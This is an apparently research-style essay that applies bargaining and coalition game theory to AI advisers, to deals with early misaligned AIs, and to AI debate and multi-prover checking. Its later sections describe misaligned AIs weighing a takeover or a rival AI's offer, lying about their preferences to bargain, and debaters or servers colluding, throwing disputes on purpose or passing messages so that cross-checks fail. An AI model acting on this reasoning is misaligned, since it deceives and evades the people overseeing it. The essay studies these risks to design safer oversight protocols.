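People also use "kingmaker" for a small party that holds the balance of power in a parliament. Suppose parties A, B and C have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and a majority requires 51. Any two parties have a majority, so each party completes a majority in two of the six orders in which the three can join a coalition. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, as in the majority game. If C dissolved and its two seats went to A, A would have 51 seats and all the power, while B would still have 49 seats but no power.

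Power can also change abruptly while C keeps its two seats:

| Seats of A, B and C | Who can form a majority | Power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | any two parties | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 48, 2 | A with either other party | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 51, 47, 2 | A alone | 1, 0, 0 |

In the middle row, A completes the majority in the four of six orders where it joins second or third. B and C each complete it in only one order, when they join second, after A.

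The same arithmetic applies to a patient who gives three AI advisers weights of 49, 49 and 2 because she considers the third unreliable. If she follows the weighted majority when choosing between two treatments, the adviser she distrusts has as much influence as either of the others. To reduce its influence, she would have to change which groups of advisers can outvote the rest.

A small party can join the winning coalition and share its gains, so unlike gladiator 3, it is not indifferent to who wins. This difference disappears if the gladiators can make binding agreements to share the prize. Gladiator 3 then has as much power as the others, even though it can never win a fight.

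### What the remedies cost

Game designers have tried several ways to discourage kingmaking. One is to reward second place, so that a player who cannot win still has something to play for. Among the gladiators, this works only if 4 moves first. It would attack 3, survive the first fight and come second, whereas attacking 5 would put it last. If 3 or 5 moves first, it remains indifferent, because 3 comes last and 5 comes second whichever opponent they attack.

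Rewarding second place creates a new problem, which Duncan calls princemaking, where a player who is certain to win decides who comes second. He suggests stopping the winner from moving while the other two play on. A scheme that did this to AI advisers would lose any further contributions from the leading adviser, including objections to what the others say.

Another approach is to hide the scores. In the board game Puerto Rico, players keep their victory points secret, so someone who has no chance may not realise it and will keep playing to win. But an attentive player can keep count, and an AI might be very good at this. A patient could similarly hide which recommendation she favours until the end, but then her advisers couldn't respond to her doubts.

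Designers can also restrict whom a player may help. Under the Stop-Next rule, a player may not leave the next player an immediate win unless every available move does so. In Nim with heaps of one and two, the first player must therefore leave two heaps of one, and the third player wins. The seating order now determines the winner instead of the first player's choice, so anyone who controls the order can decide the result.

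Players can exploit the rule, too. Duncan describes a game called Chromatix in which Pink deliberately sets up a position where Grey must stop Maroon from winning, but can only do so by completing Pink's winning line. The rule can also force players to harm themselves, as in a game called Alaric, where a player must give up second place and tie for last with no points. Duncan proposes an exception for some such cases, but it only requires players to look two moves ahead. He thinks a more general exception would be impractical because players would have to prove to each other how the rest of the game would go.

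The most drastic remedy is to remove anyone who can no longer win, as in poker when a player runs out of chips. If gladiator 3 had to leave before the first fight, 5 would beat 4 and there would be no kingmaker. But a patient who dismissed an AI adviser as soon as its recommendation fell behind might lose the only one that would point out a mistake by the other two.

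## Does bargaining still have a predictable result with three parties?

The core contains the agreements that would last, but there are often many of them. If a patient and an AI can get 10 together, but only 2 and 1 respectively on their own, they could settle on any division that gives the patient between 2 and 9. Bargaining theory tries to narrow these divisions to one. It largely succeeds with two players, but adding a third can make almost any division possible again.

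### Nash's formula

In 1950, John Nash proposed that an agreement between two players should meet four conditions. It should leave no way to make one player better off without making the other worse off. Players in identical positions should get the same. The scale on which we measure each player's utility shouldn't affect the agreement. And removing options the players wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change it either.

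Only one rule meets all four conditions. If u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities from an agreement, and q₁ and q₂ are what they get without one, the rule picks the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − q₁)(u₂ − q₂).

If the patient gets x, the AI gets 10 − x, so the rule maximises (x − 2)(9 − x). She gets 5.5 and the AI gets 4.5. Each gets what they could get alone plus half of the remaining 7.

Attitudes to risk also affect the result. Suppose an AI and another party divide a sum of 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The other party is risk-neutral, but the AI is risk-averse and values money at its square root. If x is the AI's share, the Nash bargaining solution maximises (1 − x)√x, which gives the AI a third instead of the half it would get if it were risk-neutral. The risk-averse AIs that Forethought proposes would therefore also be cheaper to bargain with.

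Nash's formula extends to any number of players by multiplying together one such term per player. But its result depends only on what happens if everyone agrees and what happens if nobody does. It gives three advisers a third of the hospital's fee each, even though any two of them could take all of it. Ray and Vohra (2024) constrain Nash's solution by what each coalition could threaten to do. In one version, a coalition threatens to leave and apply Nash's formula among its own members. Any two advisers could then threaten to leave and take half the fee each, which rules out the equal three-way split.

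### Taking turns with two players

Nash's conditions describe an agreement but not how players reach it. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein supplied a procedure, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains. Two players divide a prize of 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. They can continue for as long as they like, but a share that arrives one round later is worth only δ times as much. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players.

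Suppose whoever proposes gets x. A responder who refuses will be the next proposer and get x one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps 1 − δx. Since this must equal x,

x = 1/(1 + δ).

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474. Getting 0.526 in the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now, so the responder has no reason to hold out and the players agree immediately.

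This calculation assumes that proposers always get the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton proved the result without that assumption. Let M be the most that a proposer could get in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and m the least. A responder can get at least m by refusing and proposing next, so it won't accept less than δm, and the current proposer gets at most 1 − δm. A responder also can't get more than M in the next round, so it accepts anything above δM, and the proposer gets at least 1 − δM. Therefore M − m is at most δ(M − m), and since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

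If the first proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the responder has δ₂, the proposer gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). *Equilibrium analysis of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (Li, 2015) restates this formula. If the responder's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while the proposer's stays at 0.9, the proposer's share rises from 0.526 to 0.714. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may be in the weaker position because it discounts the future more heavily.

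As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and equally patient players approach an equal split, which matches Nash's formula. The same happens if the players don't mind waiting but each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks.

If the responder can refuse an offer and leave for a deal elsewhere, that deal changes the result only when it is worth more than the responder would get by staying. With δ at 0.9, the responder already gets 0.474, so an outside deal worth 0.3 changes nothing, because the proposer knows the responder would rather stay. An outside deal worth 0.6 forces the proposer to match it. Binmore and colleagues conclude that q in Nash's formula should be what the players get while they keep disagreeing, not what they could get by leaving. If the patient and the AI could get their 2 and 1 only by walking away for good, they would split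 the 10 equally.

Even with two players, any division can be an equilibrium if they can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99. Binmore and colleagues think this is rarely a practical problem, since people can usually divide the prize more finely than they can perceive the loss from a short delay. It could matter more for AIs that exchange offers within seconds and lose almost nothing by waiting another round.

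### How a third player breaks the prediction

In Shaked's three-player example, the players take turns proposing how to divide 1, and a proposal takes effect only if both of the others accept it. If either refuses, the next player proposes a division one round later. Binmore and colleagues show that if δ is at least ½, every possible division is the result of some subgame perfect equilibrium, including divisions that give one player everything.

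Suppose a patient and two AIs, A and B, have a δ of 0.9, and all three expect the patient to get 0.1, A to get 0.1 and B to get 0.8. The patient proposes first and asks for 0.2, offering each AI 0.4. This would double her share and quadruple A's. But the players also expect that if a proposer asks for too much, a responder who was offered less than half will get everything in the next round. If that responder is A, it rejects the 0.4, because getting everything one round later is worth 0.9. The patient then gets nothing, so she does better to propose the expected division.

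A greedy proposer can't avoid this. If it keeps anything, the other two share less than 1, so at least one of them gets less than half. A promise of the whole prize in the next round is worth δ to that player now, so δ has to be ½ or more for the promise to be worth at least half. The promise is credible because anyone who tries to keep part of the prize in the next round faces the same punishment.

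With two players, the threat fails. A lone responder can get at most the whole prize one round later, which is worth 0.9 to it now, so the proposer can offer slightly more than 0.9 and be sure of keeping almost 0.1. Shaked and Sutton's argument starts from that guarantee and rules out every division but one. With three players, the proposer might have to offer 0.9 to each of two responders. That totals 1.8, more than the whole prize, so the proposer can't guarantee itself anything and the argument lacks its first step.

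The example shows that being rational and impatient doesn't prevent players from following such an elaborate convention, not that they will follow it. Strangers might find it hard to agree on whom to reward after each greedy proposal. Copies of the same AI model might find it easier, since they are more likely to share expectations.

### Two ways to restore it

Economists can recover a single prediction by assuming that strategies are stationary, meaning that players act the same way in the same situation, whatever happened earlier. Players then can't punish anyone for a past proposal. The next proposer gets δ times the current proposer's share, and the player after that gets δ² times the current proposer's share. With δ at 0.9, the shares are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299.

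Binmore and colleagues doubt that stationarity is a reasonable assumption. Even if a player has asked for 60 percent in every round, it requires the other player to keep expecting an offer of 50 percent if that was the original plan. An AI might behave this way across separate conversations, since Redwood Research points out that by default it will forget a negotiation. But the humans will remember it, and so will the AI within a single conversation.

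The other approach changes the rules so that a player who is satisfied with an offer can take it and leave. Li credits Chae and Yang (1988) and Krishna and Serrano (1996), among others, with showing that this makes the equilibrium unique. Krishna and Serrano's *Multilateral Bargaining* extends Rubinstein's game to any number of players.

To see how exit helps, suppose the patient offers A and B a share s each, and A accepts and leaves. If B refuses, it makes the next proposal to the patient, and only 1 − s remains to divide. This is now Rubinstein's two-player game, in which B would get 1/(1 + δ) of the remainder one round later. The patient must therefore offer

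s = δ(1 − s)/(1 + δ), which gives s = δ/(1 + 2δ).

When δ is 0.9, each AI gets 0.321 and the patient keeps 0.357. Nobody can promise B the whole prize for refusing, because A has already left with part of it. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* reaches a similar result by splitting the negotiation into a series of two-player sessions. After each session, one player leaves with an agreed share and the other goes on to the next. This game also has a unique equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as players become more patient.

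Letting a party accept its share and leave makes the result predictable only if the terms are public. In *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, Baliga and Serrano (2001) show that when each responder learns only its own share, there are again several equilibrium outcomes. A patient who wants a predictable result could negotiate with each AI separately, but she would have to let each see what she has promised the other.

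### When two votes are enough

So far, every player has had to agree. If a majority can decide, a proposer needs only one other player's vote. David Baron and John Ferejohn analysed this case in 1989, with a proposer picked at random each round. Suppose the three players are equally likely to be picked and their strategies are stationary. Before each round, each player expects a third of the prize on average, so waiting for the next round is worth δ/3. The proposer offers δ/3 to one player, keeps 1 − δ/3 and gives the third player nothing. With δ at 0.9, the shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the proposer needed both votes, it would have to give each of the others 0.3 and would keep only 0.4.

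This is the majority game, except that the players move in order. The core is still empty, but the first agreement is final, so the excluded player has no chance to make a better offer. The power to propose is worth more than twice as much as a vote.

Under majority rule, a better fallback can leave a player worse off. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) study bargaining in which talks may break down after a refusal, leaving each player with a fixed fallback. If everyone must agree, a better fallback always increases a player's expected payoff. If a majority is enough, it can reduce that payoff, because proposers would have to offer the player more and so turn to someone else. Their experiments with groups of three supported several of the main predictions but not all. An AI adviser with a good fallback might therefore do worse against two rivals than in a negotiation with the patient alone.

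### Stationary play can have several results too

*Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) extends Baron and Ferejohn's model to coalitions that differ in value. It gives two examples in which three players have exactly three possible sets of stationary payoffs.

In one of them, put in terms of advisers, at least two of A, B and C must work together, and their joint work is only as good as its weakest member. B and C produce 1 together, but any group that includes A produces 0.4. Each adviser is equally likely to propose, and a proposer may also pass and wait for the next round. With δ at 0.9, B and C always propose to work with each other. What A does depends on how much the others would want for joining it:

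| What A does when it can propose | What B or C would want | Why A continues |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 0.43 | Neither is affordable |
| Recruits one of them a third of the time | 0.40 | A gains nothing either way |
| Always recruits one of them | 0.35 | A keeps the difference |

If A passes, B and C get another chance to work together, so both expect and ask for more. If A recruits one of them, the other gets nothing, so both expect and ask for less. Each pattern therefore sustains itself. Evdokimov shows that if A's contribution were above 3/7 (about 0.43), nobody would pass in any equilibrium. With three players and majority rule, the expected payoffs would then be unique.

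Outside majority rule, there can be several results even when nobody passes. In Evdokimov's other example, the three can also work alone. Alone, A produces 1 and B and C produce 2 each. Any pair produces 2.5, and all three together produce 5. A is by far the most likely to propose but is much less patient than B and C. When B proposes, bringing in both of the others adds 3 to what it could produce alone. If B and C usually work alone, B must give the others a total of 3.02 to get their consent, so working alone is better. If B and C usually bring everyone in, that amount falls to 2.9, so bringing everyone in is better. Between these is an equilibrium in which the amount is exactly 3, and B and C work alone half the time and bring everyone in the other half. There are still several results if the numbers change slightly.

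Evdokimov proves that payoffs are unique for any number of players if nobody passes in equilibrium and the players are substitutes. Roughly, players are substitutes if a proposer never drops one player because a different one must be offered more to agree. A team of AIs whose skills complement each other might not meet this condition.

### A rival bidder for an AI's help

Redwood Research's proposal to pay early misaligned AIs for their help describes the situation as "kind of a coalitional game", in which the early AI can side with the humans or with a more capable AI that comes later. Gomes (2014) identifies three-player games in which one pivotal player bargains with each of the other two, who cannot pair with each other. The early AI could be the pivotal player if the humans and the later AI had no way to deal with each other.

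How much the humans have to pay then depends on how the offers are made. Binmore and colleagues compare several procedures for one seller and two buyers, which we can apply to an early AI that knows about a security flaw. Suppose a rival AI would pay up to 1 for the information, while the humans would pay more. When offers follow each other quickly, the humans pay approximately these prices:

| How the early AI negotiates | Humans value the information at 1.5 | Humans value it at 3 |
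|---|---|---|
| Both bidders hear its offers | 1 | 1.5 |
| It talks to one bidder at a time | 0.75 | 1.5 |

When both bidders hear the offers, the early AI can use the rival to push the price up to 1. When the conversations are separate, switching to the rival would mean starting a new negotiation, from which the early AI could expect only about 0.5. Its threat to switch is therefore not credible, and the humans pay half of what the information is worth to them, as they would without a rival. If the information is worth 3 to them, half is 1.5, which is already more than the rival would pay, so the rival makes no difference under either procedure.

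Redwood Research thinks humans have a large advantage over the later AI because they already exist and can negotiate openly. That would prevent the later AI from making a competing offer. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that an AI may expect rewards from whoever is powerful in the future, even without an explicit offer. It also notes that humans may be unable to outbid others who can give the AI what it wants, or may have to offer more than they are willing to give.

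The value of an offer also depends on how much the AI trusts it. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers a human offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50 percent chance that humans will keep the promise, and the AI discounts the offer by another half because it can't fully trust the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5 percent of future resources to it. That is slightly better than attempting a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success. A rival AI might then offer to raise that chance to 30 percent and share the proceeds equally. If the first AI trusts the rival completely, this offer is worth 15 percent, more than the humans' offer. If it thinks the rival is only 50 percent likely to share, the rival's offer is worth 7.5 percent, less than the humans' offer. The *Notes* argue that humans and misaligned AIs both find it hard to make credible promises, so a reasonable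 effort by humans to become more trustworthy could change which side an AI prefers.

Differences between the AIs also help make a deal possible. If all the AIs had the same goals and acted as one, and both they and the humans valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last, the two sides would be in a zero-sum game with nothing to trade. But an AI that expects a rival with different goals to take over has a reason to help the humans prevent it.

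Humans can benefit from competition as well. According to Redwood Research, the most they should be willing to pay an AI depends partly on whether they could make a deal with another. Binmore and colleagues describe one procedure in which a seller is repeatedly matched at random with one of two identical buyers. The seller gets almost the whole gain when offers follow each other quickly. If there is instead one buyer and two sellers, humans who need evidence that either of two AIs can provide could get it for very little.

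If the humans need both AIs to cooperate, for example because either one alone could sabotage a safety project, their situation is closer to Shaked's example. Separate agreements with public terms would then make the result more predictable than a single agreement that each AI can veto.

All these models assume that the bargainers know each other's preferences. Humans may not know what a misaligned AI wants or how long it will wait, and Redwood Research points out that an AI has reasons to misrepresent such things to get a better deal. Binmore and colleagues explain that when players don't know each other's preferences, even two-player games typically have very many equilibria, because the theory doesn't determine what a player should conclude from an unexpected offer. If an AI turns down a generous payment, the humans can't tell from the refusal alone whether it has a better offer from another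 AI or is only holding out for more.

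## Does debate still reward the truth with three debaters?

Unlike bargainers, two debaters don't need to know what the other wants, because whatever one gains the other loses. But for the judge to learn the truth, someone has to make a lying debater lose, and in a two-player debate only the liar's one opponent can do that.

### How two debaters find a false claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some large number. Suppose the limit is one million. The correct answer is 78,498, but debater A claims 78,500. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million.

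A must also state how many primes there are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to A's false total of 78,500, so at least one of them is false. Debater B picks a half with a false count, A splits that half in two, and they repeat this until only one number is left, after 20 splits. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and A loses. If A had told the truth, it would have won whichever half B picked.

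Short debates can therefore settle questions that depend on a huge number of facts. Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates judged by a human.

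"AI safety via debate" includes a small experiment in which a program judged which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge saw only six pixels, which an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing. It was right 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name its digit at the start, but 74.4 percent when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. A liar does better when it doesn't have to stick to one answer, which is why debaters commit to their answers first.

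In the prime-counting debate, B must choose 20 times which half of the range to search. One bad choice is enough to protect A's lie, because the search moves to a range where A's count is correct and can no longer reach the mistake. B chooses carefully because it wins if A loses. Now suppose a third debater, C, makes every second choice, ten in all, but only A or B can win. Like gladiator 3, C gains nothing by choosing well, so A could protect its lie by offering C a small reward for one bad choice.

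*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a more general reason why two debaters are easier to analyse. In its model, the debaters first choose answers and then argue. Once the answers are fixed, the arguing is a two-player zero-sum game with a single value. Each debater can therefore work out how well an answer would do against any other without knowing which equilibrium they will play. With three debaters, whether an answer wins can depend on whom the others decide to help.

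### A separate pair for every step

Irving and colleagues considered using more than two debaters. In their scheme, each step of the debate has its own pair, an Alice and a Bob, who make one statement each. The judge sees all the statements and picks a winner from each pair. Because each pair is judged separately, the Alice at step 7 has no reason to defend a lie or a mistake by the Alice at step 2. An ordinary debate is a special case in which all the Alices share one score.

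But the judge's task becomes harder. An amateur can tell who won a game of Go but often can't tell which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Debaters also have a new way to act as kingmakers. The scores within each pair are opposed, but what the debaters say at step 7 may affect the verdict on step 2, in which they have no stake.

Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. For a two-player zero-sum game written out as a table, a computer can find one in polynomial time (the class P), meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Irving and colleagues point out that with more than two players, the problem requires the larger class PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but are thought to have no fast general method.

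With three players, keeping the game zero-sum doesn't make equilibria easy to find, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who receives whatever makes the payoffs add to zero. The first two players keep any interests they shared. Still, PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result, and training only has to find approximate equilibria of particular games. The result gives us reason to expect that three debaters will be hard to train, but it doesn't show that they would lie.

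### Why two tell the truth and three lie

A version of Sornwanee's model with numbers shows how adding a third debater can make all the answers false.

An operation would be better for a patient than a drug, but she initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the drug is better. The debaters know that the operation is better. They make their recommendations in turn, each hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, she has to accept their answer. Otherwise, they argue for five rounds, each presenting one piece of evidence per round for its own answer.

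The patient keeps a score for each treatment. A piece of evidence adds 1 to the drug's score or 1.1 to the operation's, because the truth is slightly easier to argue. The drug starts with a lead of 0.41, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. She chooses the treatment with the higher score and randomly picks one of the debaters who recommended it. That debater gets a reward of 1. The debaters also slightly prefer her to be wrong, so each loses 0.1 if she chooses the operation.

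With one debater on each side, the operation gains 5.5 points and the drug gains 5. The difference of 0.5 is just enough to overcome the drug's lead, so the truth wins. The payoffs for two debaters are:

| First recommends | Second recommends | Patient chooses | First gets | Second gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Operation | Operation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Operation | Drug | Operation | 0.9 | −0.1 |
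| Drug | Operation | Operation | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Drug | Drug | Drug | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can find the subgame perfect equilibrium by starting with the last decision. If the first debater recommends the operation, the second gets 0.4 by agreeing and −0.1 by disagreeing. If the first recommends the drug, the second gets 0.9 by disagreeing and 0.5 by agreeing. The second debater therefore always recommends the operation. The first can predict this, so it also recommends the operation and gets 0.4 instead of −0.1.

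With three debaters, the patient follows the majority. If two of them argue for the drug, the drug gains 10 points while the operation gains 5.5, and she ends up more than 99 percent sure of the wrong answer.

| Recommendations | Patient chooses | Each debater for the operation gets | Each debater for the drug gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 operation | Operation | 0.23 | |
| 2 operation, 1 drug | Operation | 0.40 | −0.10 |
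| 1 operation, 2 drug | Drug | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 drug | Drug | | 0.33 |

If the first two debaters agree, the third does best by joining them. If they disagree, the third decides which side wins. It gets 0.4 for siding with the operation and 0.5 for siding with the drug, so it chooses the drug.

The second debater takes this into account. If the first has recommended the operation, the second gets 0.23 by agreeing but 0.5 by recommending the drug, because the third will then recommend the drug too. If the first has recommended the drug, the second gets 0.33 by agreeing and nothing by disagreeing, so it recommends the drug either way. The first debater would get nothing by telling the truth, so it also recommends the drug. All three agree, so there is no debate and the patient never hears the case for the operation.

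The outcome depends on the third debater's preference for the patient to be wrong, though a preference of 0.001 would have been enough. If the debaters cared only about being chosen, the third would get 0.5 whichever side it joined when the other two disagreed. It would then be free to choose either side, like a kingmaker, and there would be one equilibrium in which everybody tells the truth and another in which everybody lies.

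Sornwanee extends this reasoning to any number of debaters, n. If the extra persuasiveness of true evidence is below 1/n, the preference for the patient to be wrong is below 1/n², and the debate is long enough, all the debaters tell the truth when n is even and all lie when n is odd. With an even number, the truth wins ties, so a lie needs at least two more debaters on its side than the truth has. With an odd number, there are no ties, so the truth's small advantage never matters.

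A second theorem covers the mirror case, in which the truth is slightly harder to argue and the debaters slightly prefer the patient to be right. Odd numbers then tell the truth and even numbers lie. Sornwanee's theorems leave out the other two combinations, but the same backward induction gives the results in the last two rows here:

| Easier to argue | Debaters prefer the patient to be | Two debaters | Three debaters |
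|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Wrong | All truthful | All false |
| Falsehood | Right | All false | All truthful |
| Truth | Right | All truthful | All truthful |
| Falsehood | Wrong | All false | All false |

Adding a third debater makes the answer depend only on what the debaters want, instead of only on which side is easier to argue. That is a serious loss, since the purpose of debate is to get honest answers from AIs whose preferences we don't know or don't trust.

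### Counting evidence instead of debaters

This small model has only two possible answers, and every debater knows the truth and has the same preferences. They mainly want to be chosen, whereas an adviser might care more about what the patient does. It would be surprising if the difference between odd and even numbers of debaters appeared so neatly among real language models, which may not reason backwards like this at all. It matters more whether the three-debater result holds under reasonable changes to the rules.

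Making the debaters answer simultaneously doesn't solve the problem. Two debaters would still tell the truth, because each gets more by choosing the operation, whatever the other says. With three, each wants to join the majority, so there is a truthful equilibrium and a false one, but only the false one is coalition-proof. If all three are truthful, two of them can switch to the drug together and get 0.5 each instead of 0.23, and neither would gain by switching back. If all three lie, two of them could get 0.4 each instead of 0.33 by switching to the operation together, but either could then get 0.5 by going back to the drug.

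The patient's way of counting evidence matters more. She treats each piece as independent and ignores that the debaters selected it. If two debaters describe the same clinical trial in different words, she will count it twice. A lone truthful debater could overcome this only if each piece of its evidence were worth at least 2.09 points instead of 1.1.

Suppose she instead counts evidence once per answer, so the operation gains 5.5 points and the drug gains 5, no matter how many debaters support each. Sornwanee doesn't analyse this rule, but we can work out the payoffs in the same way. The operation now wins if at least one debater recommends it.

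| What the other two recommend | A debater gets, for the operation | A debater gets, for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Both operation | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| One of each | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Both drug | 0.90 | 0.33 |

In every row, a debater now gets a larger reward for telling the truth than for lying, so all three tell the truth, whether they answer in turn or simultaneously. The same holds for any larger number of debaters. The new rule only makes three debaters as good as two. It can't help if falsehoods are easier to argue than truths, because a single liar would then be enough to mislead the patient.

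It also doesn't remove every reason for a side deal. The three debaters get 0.33 each if they all lie and 0.23 if they all tell the truth, so they would all sign a binding agreement to lie. Two debaters have the same incentive, since they get 0.5 each by lying and 0.4 by telling the truth. Even the two-player game isn't quite zero-sum, because both debaters slightly prefer the patient to be wrong. But the agreement now has to include all three debaters, and any of them could raise its payoff from 0.33 to 0.9 by breaking the agreement.

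Counting evidence once per answer also creates a risk if the patient hears from only one representative of each side. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), which is about disputes over the results of computations, warns that a dishonest party can support the correct result and then lose on purpose. Suppose A and C recommend the operation, B recommends the drug, and C speaks for the operation. If C argues so badly that the drug wins, C gets 0 instead of 0.4, while B gets 1 instead of −0.1. B and C would therefore both gain, at A's expense, if B paid C anything between 0.4 and 1.1. To prevent this, the patient has to let A make its own case and count the best version of each argument.

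### When one honest AI is enough

*Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012) describes a setting in which additional parties cannot outvote an honest one. A client with a weak computer hands a calculation to two or more servers and gets the correct result as long as at least one of them is honest.

One way to do this resembles the prime-counting debate. If two servers report different results, the client searches their records for the first step where they differ and carries out that step itself. For a calculation with a million steps, the search takes about 20 comparisons. A third server that supports the liar can force the client to settle another dispute, but it can't change the result of the step the client checks. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype that handles Windows programs and proved practical on real cloud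 servers.

Colluding servers can still waste time. If every server claims a different result, the client can run a knockout tournament, in which an honest server among eight needs to win only three disputes. But if several servers claim the same result, one of them may be planning to lose on purpose. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* concludes that an honest party can't in general let another party with the same claim represent it. The paper therefore uses a procedure whose length grows in proportion to the number of parties.

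Deposits can make such obstruction expensive. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* describes a proposal in which the winner of a dispute gets its own deposit back and receives half of the loser's. If two colluding parties deposit 100 each and stage a dispute, they lose 50 between them. If the winner received the loser's whole deposit, staging disputes would cost them nothing.

The same approach can work when the client can't check every step of a calculation. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a researcher who wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing a prediction requires an expensive experiment. Two other AIs, called provers, report what such experiments would show, and one of them is honest. If they disagree, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments to find out which prover is honest, and then relies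 on that prover.

With a more elaborate procedure, the researcher can still run only one experiment and pick a model whose error rate is almost as low as the better model's. With a single prover, the researcher would have to test almost every possible input to get comparable precision. However, the provers in the more elaborate procedure may need an enormous amount of computation.

With three provers, catching one liar no longer shows that both of the others are honest. But the researcher can repeat the process with the remaining two, so if at least one prover is honest, the simple procedure needs at most two experiments, and two dishonest provers gain no advantage from outnumbering the honest one.

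Debate itself can have this property. Kovařík and Carey analyse debates in which debaters may reveal only facts that the judge can verify, and each debater's score is its opponent's error minus its own. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal, honesty is optimal, because an honest debater can reveal them all whatever its opponent does.

The proof that debate rewards the truth is for two debaters, but it extends to three if we score each debater by comparing its error with the average error of the other two. An honest debater can reveal every relevant fact, so its error is zero and its score is at least zero. Since the three scores add to zero, the other two can't get a combined score above zero, even by working together. This is a constant-sum game in which pairs gain nothing by cooperating, so its core isn't empty. But if there are too many facts for one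 debater to reveal, two allies can use their extra turns to choose most of what the judge sees.

All these methods depend on a reliable final check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that small errors in the verifier's feedback can cause disproportionately large errors in what a system learns from debaters. It also finds that opposed debaters can be worse teachers than cooperating ones. Opposition protects against collusion, but it may be a drawback when the AIs would have been honest anyway.

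Multi-prover proofs use extra AIs without assuming that any of them is honest. A verifier questions two powerful provers separately. With one prover, or with two that can talk to each other, a verifier limited to quick calculations can check any claim in PSPACE. If the two can't communicate, it can check claims in the class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for the verifier to read.

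For example, a patient might ask one AI ten questions and ask a second AI just one of the ten, chosen at random. The second AI doesn't know what else she has asked, so it can't adapt its answer to the other questions. If the first AI has adapted its answers so that any of them differ from what the second would say, she has at least a one in ten chance of catching a difference each time she does this. The AIs may agree on a story in advance, but that story has to survive all her other checks.

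If the second AI can find out what the first was asked and how it answered, it can repeat the same lie, and comparing their answers won't expose it. A third AI could ruin the method just by carrying messages between them. Multi-prover proofs therefore require that the AIs can't communicate, which is almost the opposite of an ordinary debate, where the debaters hear everything and are supposed to respond to each other.

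### What the newer protocols would keep

The prime-counting debate assumes that B can tell which half contains A's mistake, which isn't always possible. A might divide the possible factors of a very large number into several ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so B knows that at least one of these claims is false. But both debaters may be unable to find a factor, and B would then have to guess which claim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

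*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by changing the second debater's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false but neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can't find a large error in these estimates, so she gains little by hiding the false claim.

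If a third AI joins Bob's side, an honest Alice can still secure a positive average payoff, because her guarantee holds against an estimator with any amount of computing power. The guarantee requires that she can break her argument into claims she can answer, and that small changes in the probabilities of those claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion.

An honest Bob has less protection because the proof constructs a successful strategy for him only after Alice has chosen hers, and his strategy can depend on hers. If a third AI secretly helps Alice find errors in his estimates, a Bob who has trained against Alice alone may lose. The theorem would still apply if Bob trained against both of them together, although he might need more computing power.

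The guarantee that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's payoff low also holds only on average over questions. A third AI that influences which questions people ask could steer them towards the few where Alice gets away with a wrong answer.

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* avoids both of these weaknesses. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a treatment, and concludes that most of them do. A majority is 50, so if her conclusion is false, she has misrepresented at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice had claimed that exactly 50 papers support the treatment, a single false claim could make her conclusion false, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of picking it. The protocol therefore lets him reject arguments that are too sensitive to small errors.

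If the paper Bob picks is too complicated to judge, Alice breaks down its claim in turn. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, Bob catches a lie on average at least once in 64 attempts. About 190 attempts would give him a 95 percent chance of catching it.

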